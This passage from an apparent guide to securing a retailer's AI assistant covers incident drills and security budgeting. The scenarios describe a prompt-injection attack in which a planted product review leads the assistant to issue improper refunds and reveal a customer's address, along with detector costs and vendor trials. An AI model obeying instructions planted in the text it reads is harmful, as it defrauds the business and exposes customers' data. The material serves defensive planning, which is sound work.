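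One round of updates wasn't enough. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete earlier fix for PHP2Shell.

### Running a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an incident talk through an invented one. The retailer needs the security employee, engineer, finance manager, lawyer and head of customer service, and ideally someone from the model provider. A facilitator reveals new facts over two hours:

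1. **Start:** Finance reports 60 suspicious refunds, and the only manager who may turn off refunds is on a plane.
2. **After 20 minutes:** An engineer replays a conversation and sees no problem.
3. **After 45 minutes:** The provider says that it needs two days to find its records.
4. **After 70 minutes:** The refund claim reappears in a new chat, although staff have deleted the review.
5. **After 90 minutes:** A customer complains that the assistant revealed a stranger's address, and PHP releases an emergency fix.

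A discussion can show that nobody has the authority to act, but people are poor at estimating how long technical work will take. The retailer should therefore also run a practical drill on a copy of the assistant in which the facilitator has planted a known number of malicious items. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until someone orders refunds off | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
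| Time to turn refunds off after the order | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Conversations found that read the planted review | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Copies found in notes and summaries | 6 of 6 | 2 |
| Refunds repeated after the restore | None | 3 |
| Correct regulator and deadline named | Within 30 minutes of the complaint | 20 minutes |

The retailer can fix the first failure the same day by letting the employee on call turn off refunds without asking a manager. The four missed copies are more serious, because any of them could restart the attack after the team had declared it over. An engineer should record which documents went into each note and summary, and the team should repeat that part of the drill within a month.

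## Budgeting for AI security tools and staff

The retailer can't pay for every control, test and drill at once, so it has to decide how much to spend and what to buy first. An estimate of what attacks are likely to cost is a better starting point than what similar companies spend, even though the estimate depends on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows well. Many companies start with what similar companies spend because those figures are easy to find.

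### What other companies spend on security

IANS, a research firm that advises heads of security, surveys their budgets every year with the recruitment firm Artico Search. For the *2025 Security Budget Summary Report*, IANS surveyed 587 heads of security between April and August 2025. They reported average budget growth of 4%, half the previous year's rate. Security spending equaled 10.9% of their companies' IT spending and 0.69% of revenue. Staff accounted for 39% of the security budget and software for 29%. Only about 6% of the respondents worked in retail or hospitality.

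The 2026 edition, published in September, covers 500 executives. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that budgets grew 5% on average, but median growth was zero. Budgets stayed flat at 45% of the companies and fell at another 10%. Software's share of budgets rose to 35%, two percentage points below the share for staff.

Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* describes a 2026 benchmark survey of the retailer's own industry by RH-ISAC, a group through which retailers and hotel companies share threat information. Average security spending rose from 0.57% of revenue in 2024 to 0.75% in 2025. The article gives no sample size, and its figures are inconsistent. It puts IT spending at 3.9% of revenue and security at 5.8% of the IT budget, which would make security only 0.23% of revenue. The averages may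 come from different groups of companies.

Figures for AI alone are less reliable. IANS made AI a separate spending category for the first time in 2026, and it came to 3% of security budgets. But Hinton reports that only 24% of the companies track AI spending separately, while the rest include it in general security spending or pay for it from other departments' budgets. The category also doesn't clearly distinguish between protecting a company's AI systems and buying security tools that use AI. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* has the same problem in its forecast that the share of security budgets spent on "agentic solutions" will more than triple to 15%.

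### Why a peer average doesn't show what a company needs

If the retailer has annual revenue of $1 billion, the retail average would give it a security budget of $7.5 million, and 3% of that, or $225,000, would be for AI. The previous year's average would have given it a security budget of $5.7 million, although nothing about the retailer had changed.

Company size also distorts the average. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that budgets in the IANS survey range from about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at those above $10 billion. That is about 1% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue and 0.3% for one with $10 billion.

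Surveys also differ on how fast security spending is growing. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 12%, based on 302 respondents to the consultancy's March survey, while IANS put it at 4%. The two firms presumably surveyed different kinds of companies, and a security chief could cite whichever figure better supports a budget request.

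More fundamentally, an average reflects what companies could afford as much as what they needed. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, quotes IANS's conclusion that ownership and financial performance matter most for budget growth. Budgets grew by an average of 14% at companies backed by venture capital and 1% at non-profits, and it's hard to believe that the danger grew 14 times as fast at the start-ups. Risk plays some part, since 48% of security chiefs with growing budgets named it as a reason. But in 2025 only 11% of IANS's respondents considered their teams adequately staffed, so a company that matches the average may be copying budgets that most security chiefs think are too small. (They do have an interest in saying so.)

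Two retailers with the same revenue can face very different risks. If one retailer's AI assistant only gives opening hours and the other's can look up orders and pay refunds, the second needs far more protection. Spending benchmarks are still useful as a rough check. A retailer that spends a tenth of what its competitors do should be able to explain why.

### IBM's study of what breaches cost

The most quoted figures on losses come from a yearly study conducted by the Ponemon Institute and sponsored and analysed by IBM, which sells security products. IBM (2026) says the latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million. Ponemon interviewed more than 3,550 security staff and executives at these organisations, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026),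 so the cost figures are based largely on what employees told interviewers.

Joos (2026) reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for other incidents. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five organisations had an attack on an AI model or application, and that 92% of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI.

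Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the retailer can't use the study to estimate how likely a breach is. The study also doesn't show that AI caused the extra $630,000, because companies that use a lot of AI may be larger, hold more data or operate in expensive countries. The average breach cost $11.5 million in the United States and $3.04 million in South Africa, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

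The $5.33 million figure may not be the cost of an attack on an AI system. If every breach falls into either the $5.33 million or the $4.70 million group, about 46% of breaches must have involved AI for the overall average to be $4.99 million. That is more than twice the share of organisations whose AI came under attack, which was one in five. The $5.33 million group may also include breaches involving employees' use of AI tools that their company never approved, which played a part in 43% of incidents according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

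IBM also gives an average of $5.89 million for prompt injection, which seems closer to the retailer's problem. That average would come from only some of about 120 organisations (one in five of 602), so a few expensive cases could raise it a lot. The study covers breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records. If the assistant can look up two million customers, the worst breach would be far larger.

The 92% means little without the share of other organisations that also lacked the controls. IBM provides something close to it, because only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, the comparison works out as follows:

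| | Lacked AI access controls | Had them |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 361 | 241 |
| Those with an attack on their AI | 110 | 10 |
| Share with an attack on their AI | 30% | 4% |

Organisations without the controls were thus about seven times as likely to report an attack on their AI. This is much more striking than the 92% alone, but it probably overstates the effect of the controls. Having "proper" controls may be a stricter test than having any controls, and managers who have just dealt with an attack will tend to call their controls inadequate. Companies that restrict access to AI are probably careful in other ways too. Still, limiting access is cheap, so it would be worth doing even if the true effect were much smaller.

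The savings that security vendors quote are also correlations, which don't show that the tools caused the savings. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work than at those that used none. But a company that can afford extensive automation can usually afford better staff and backups too. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the cost of a breach at $4.32 million if it is contained within 200 days and $5.65 million if it takes longer, and attributes the difference almost entirely to speed. Larger and messier breaches also take longer to contain, so the difference could partly reflect how severe the breaches were.

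### Expected annual loss

An *expected annual loss* is the yearly probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. If the retailer assumes a 10% chance of a serious AI-related breach and uses IBM's $5.33 million as the cost, its expected loss is $533,000 a year. It would lose nothing in nine years out of ten and $5.33 million in the other.

The $533,000 figure covers a data breach but not improper refunds, whose worst case the retailer has already limited in code. Spending the full amount would make sense only if it removed the entire risk, which no amount of money can do.

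Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the standard model for deciding how much to spend on security in 2002. They assumed that security spending has diminishing returns, because a sensible company first fixes the weaknesses that are most serious and cheapest to fix. The company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

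Suppose that spending z dollars a year reduces the retailer's expected loss to

R(z) = 533,000 / (1 + z/100,000)

The first $100,000 halves the loss, to $266,500. The next $100,000 avoids only another $89,000, so it isn't worth spending in full. To find the best amount, the retailer minimises its total cost, z + R(z). Setting the derivative to zero gives

5.33 / (1 + z/100,000)² = 1

so 1 + z/100,000 = √5.33 ≈ 2.31, and z is about $131,000. The remaining expected loss is about $231,000, which makes a total of $362,000.

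The total hardly changes near this point. Spending $100,000 instead would raise the retailer's total by only $5,000, and spending $200,000 would raise it by $16,000. Given the formula, the last $20,000 of the budget isn't worth arguing over, and the inputs matter much more.

### The 37% ceiling and its critics

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a company should spend at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss on reducing that loss. For the retailer, the limit is $196,000. They proved this limit for two families of formulas, and the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov later extended it to every case in which each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining loss than the dollar before it.

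The proof is short. Write the remaining loss as R(z) = R(0) × e^(−g), where g measures how much protection the company has bought. Under the condition, g grows ever more slowly as spending rises, so g is at least z × g′, where g′ is its current rate of growth. At the best level of spending, the last dollar avoids one dollar of loss, which means that g′ × R(z) = 1. Multiplying both sides by z gives

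z = z × g′ × R(z) ≤ g × R(z) = R(0) × g × e^(−g)

The largest possible value of g × e^(−g) is 1/e, so z can't exceed R(0)/e.

Critics have attacked the condition. Kjell Hausken pointed out in 2006 that some protection does little until a company has bought most of it. Suppose the retailer could remove 90% of its expected loss only by replacing its whole customer login system, at $400,000 a year, and replacing half of it would achieve nothing. The full replacement would still be worthwhile, since $400,000 plus the remaining expected loss of $53,300 is less than $533,000, but the spending would be 75% of the original expected loss. The 37% rule is therefore a reasonable check on a collection of small improvements but a poor reason to reject one large project.

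A more practical objection is that nobody knows the probability of a breach. The table varies only that probability, keeping the $5.33 million cost and the same formula for diminishing returns.

| Yearly probability | Expected loss before spending | Best spending | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $53,300 | $0 | $53,300 |
| 2% | $106,600 | $3,000 | $103,000 |
| 5% | $266,500 | $63,000 | $163,000 |
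| 10% | $533,000 | $131,000 | $231,000 |
| 20% | $1,066,000 | $226,000 | $326,000 |

At a probability of 1%, the model's optimal budget is zero, because even the first dollar avoids only 53 cents of loss. For a retailer that can't tell whether its risk is 2% or 20%, the optimal budget could be anywhere from $3,000 to $226,000, a range too wide to be much help. The retailer could narrow it with its own incident history and its insurer's estimate. IBM's study helps a little. If one in five breaches involved an attack on AI, and we also assume that a quarter of comparable retailers suffered a breach each year, the probability would be 5%.

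The other guess in the formula, how quickly spending reduces the loss, matters less for the budget. At a 10% probability, the best spending would be $113,000 if $50,000 were enough to halve the loss, and $126,000 if halving it took $200,000. If the security tools were less effective in this way, though, the retailer's remaining loss would double from $163,000 to $326,000.

Expected loss also treats a 10% chance of losing $5.33 million as equal to a 1% chance of losing $53 million, even though the larger loss could bankrupt the company. Insurance may address that risk better than more tools would. The calculation includes only the retailer's own costs. If a breach also did customers $2 million of harm, counting that harm would raise the optimal spending at a 10% breach probability from $131,000 to $171,000.

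### The cost of each item

An employee's time costs far more than most of the computing. The table shows estimated yearly costs for the retailer's million texts a month. The estimates assume a security employee costs $120,000 a year, or $62.50 an hour, including taxes and benefits.

| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on every text | $2,200 | $0.18 per 1,000 texts |
| Large model as a judge on every text | $228,000 to $2.2 million | $19 to $181 per 1,000 texts |
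| Searchable log storage | $900 | 24 gigabytes a month at an assumed $3 each |
| Testing | $21,000 | Four rounds of 80 hours, plus $180 of model use per round |
| Licence for a separate AI security product | $60,000 | An assumed quote |
| One security employee | $120,000 | Assumed |

The detector prices are Chen and colleagues' figures for web pages. At those prices, checking everything with a leading commercial model could cost more than the $533,000 it is supposed to protect.

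Log storage is cheap because text is small. If the assistant has 200,000 conversations a month and each produces 120 kilobytes of records, a month's logs would total 24 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A monitoring company may charge many times more to keep the logs ready to search. The retailer can move older logs to cheaper storage, but investigators will wait longer for them.

A detector also delays the assistant's replies, which doesn't show up on an invoice. If the assistant reads five outside texts in a conversation and checks them one after another, the small classifier that Lan and colleagues timed would add about 0.2 seconds and the large model almost 20 seconds. Checking all five at once would cut the large model's delay to about four seconds, but some customers would still think the chat window was broken. The retailer could avoid most of this delay by checking reviews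 when customers post them, before the assistant needs them.

Besides the licence, the retailer also has to pay for staff time to install the product, adjust it and read its reports. In IANS's 2025 report, Steve Martano of Artico Search says security chiefs often have budget for tools but not for more staff, so their teams can't make full use of what they buy. The retailer should put both costs in the same budget request.

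### Paying people to read false alarms

Reading alerts can easily become the largest cost. The retailer's detector raises about 13,300 false alarms a month. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 1,100 hours, or seven full-time analysts. That costs roughly $830,000 a year, which is more than the retailer would save even if the analysts prevented all of its expected loss. Reading the alerts for the 1,000 real attacks would take another 83 hours a month.

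There are several cheaper ways to handle the same alerts. The table leaves out the time spent on real attacks.

| Way of handling alerts | Hours a month | Analysts | Staff cost a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every alert | 1,108 | 6.9 | $831,000 | Readers get tired and miss attacks |
| A second model closes 90% of false alarms first | 111 | 0.7 | $83,000 | The model may also close real alerts |
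| A stricter threshold leaves 500 false alarms | 42 | 0.3 | $31,000 | More than half of the attacks raise no alert |
| Code withholds the refund tool, and nobody reads the alerts | 16 | 0.1 | $12,000 | Investigators learn of attacks late |

At the prices above, automatic triage costs between $270 and $2,600 a month, because the expensive model reads only the 14,300 flagged texts, not the whole million. But the 90% is an assumption, and one of Lan and colleagues' tests gives a reason to doubt it, because the large model they used as a reviewer rejected most harmless inputs. Before relying on triage, the retailer should measure on its own alerts what share of false alarms the model closes and what share of planted attacks it closes by mistake. If the model closed 10% of real alerts, it would dismiss 100 detected attacks a month before anyone saw them.

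The stricter threshold comes from the earlier invented example, in which the detector catches 45% of attacks at a threshold of 0.95. The loss of detection is less serious than it looks, because seven tired analysts would also miss some attacks, and the limits on refunds and data still constrain attacks that raise no alert.

In the last option, employees spend the 16 hours on the six or seven extra refunds a day that the assistant can no longer issue. This option combines well with the stricter threshold. Code acts on every flagged text, and a person reads only the 500 or so most suspicious ones, along with the real attacks among them. False alarms would then cost a total of about $43,000 a year in staff time.

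Staffing needs depend on response time as well as hours of reading. The retailer's plan to switch off refunds within 15 minutes requires someone to be available at all hours. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time employees, or about five with holidays and illness. Few retailers could justify that for one assistant. It would cost much less to give the engineers already on call at night for the website a single button that turns refunds off. An outside monitoring company could also watch at night, provided the contract allows it to use the button.

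### What to buy first

The retailer can rank possible purchases by the loss each avoids per dollar. It should recalculate after every purchase, because each control can only reduce the loss that remains. The table starts from the expected loss of $533,000. All the percentages are invented, and each applies to the loss remaining when the retailer buys that item.

| Purchase | Yearly cost | Share of remaining loss it removes | Loss avoided per dollar, bought alone | Loss avoided per dollar, bought in this order |
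|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower limits on what the assistant can look up and do | $15,000 | 30% | $10.70 | $10.70 |
| A separate identity and short-lived keys for each agent | $20,000 | 25% | $6.70 | $4.70 |
| Testing before each model update | $21,000 | 15% | $3.80 | $2.00 |
| Alerts on actions that should never happen, with an on-call rota | $30,000 | 15% | $2.70 | $1.20 |
| A separate AI security product | $60,000 | 20% | $1.80 | $0.70 |
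| Analysts to read every detector alert | $831,000 | 20% | $0.13 | $0.05 |

If the retailer had no other protection, the AI security product would avoid nearly two dollars of loss for every dollar spent. With the four cheaper measures in place, it avoids only 70 cents of loss per dollar, so the retailer should leave it out. A vendor's estimate will usually be close to the larger figure, because the vendor compares a customer that has the product with one that has no protection. The last row of the table assumes the retailer has not bought the product.

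The four measures worth buying cost $86,000 together and reduce the expected loss to about $202,000. The formula in the earlier example gave a budget of $131,000, but it assumed that the retailer could buy security in any amount. When the retailer has a real list of measures, it should work down the list and stop after the last one that avoids more loss than it costs.

Controls are also less independent in practice than in the table. Narrow permissions and separate identities stop some of the same attacks, and alerts don't work without logs. If the probability is 5% instead of 10%, every figure per dollar halves, so the on-call alerts would avoid only 60 cents of losses per dollar spent and testing would barely break even.

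Some spending doesn't need to be ranked. The retailer has to protect personal data and review its payment logs regardless of the calculations, and a company that wants to claim conformity with ETSI's standard has to test its system before deployment. The refund cap hardly needs a calculation either, since it takes an engineer only a few days.

### Separate AI security products or existing tools

Most of the purchases at the top of the list extend systems the retailer already has. Its identity system can issue a key for each agent, and its log store can hold the assistant's records. IBM's study gives some support for starting with these purchases. In the study, 27% of attacks on AI came through compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and 27% came through badly configured cloud services, both of which ordinary security tools already look for.

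Existing security tools can miss attacks on AI systems. A product that watches for stolen passwords can't tell whether a kettle review contains an instruction to an AI assistant, and it may never receive the review's text. Separate AI security products can check text for such instructions, attack a test copy of the assistant, and show which document led to each of the assistant's actions. Few companies have these products. In BCG's survey, only 16% of the 70 people who answered a question about AI controls said their company used prompt-injection detection.

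BCG found that companies with more AI controls were far less likely to report serious harm from attacks on AI or leaks to AI tools. It compared 18 respondents with many controls to 26 with few, and the companies with many controls probably had better security in general. BCG also warns that many vendors overpromise.

Companies are moving towards fewer security suppliers. Most of the security chiefs in BCG's survey had already consolidated their vendors in 18 of 24 product categories. A small team has good reasons to do the same, because each product adds a screen to check and a contract to negotiate. A new product that inspects prompts also receives customers' personal data, and it can become a way in for attackers. The first compromise of LiteLLM began with a security scanner. But established vendors are asking customers to pay more for AI features, and a feature added to an old product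 may be weaker than a specialist's version.

The retailer can settle this with a trial. Suppose testers plant 300 attacks in a copy of the assistant that already has the cheaper controls, and 240 of them fail. If the vendor's product then catches 30 of the remaining 60, the retailer would be paying to stop those 30 attacks, though the vendor may advertise a detection rate of 90%.

If attacks through planted text account for half of the remaining $202,000 in expected loss, stopping half of them avoids about $50,000 in losses a year, which is less than the $60,000 licence. The testers should also run a free classifier on the same 60 attacks. If it catches 20 of those the product caught, the product adds protection against only ten attacks, worth about $17,000 a year. A retailer that still wants the product should sign for one year and repeat the trial before renewing, since both the attacks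 and the free alternatives will have changed by then.
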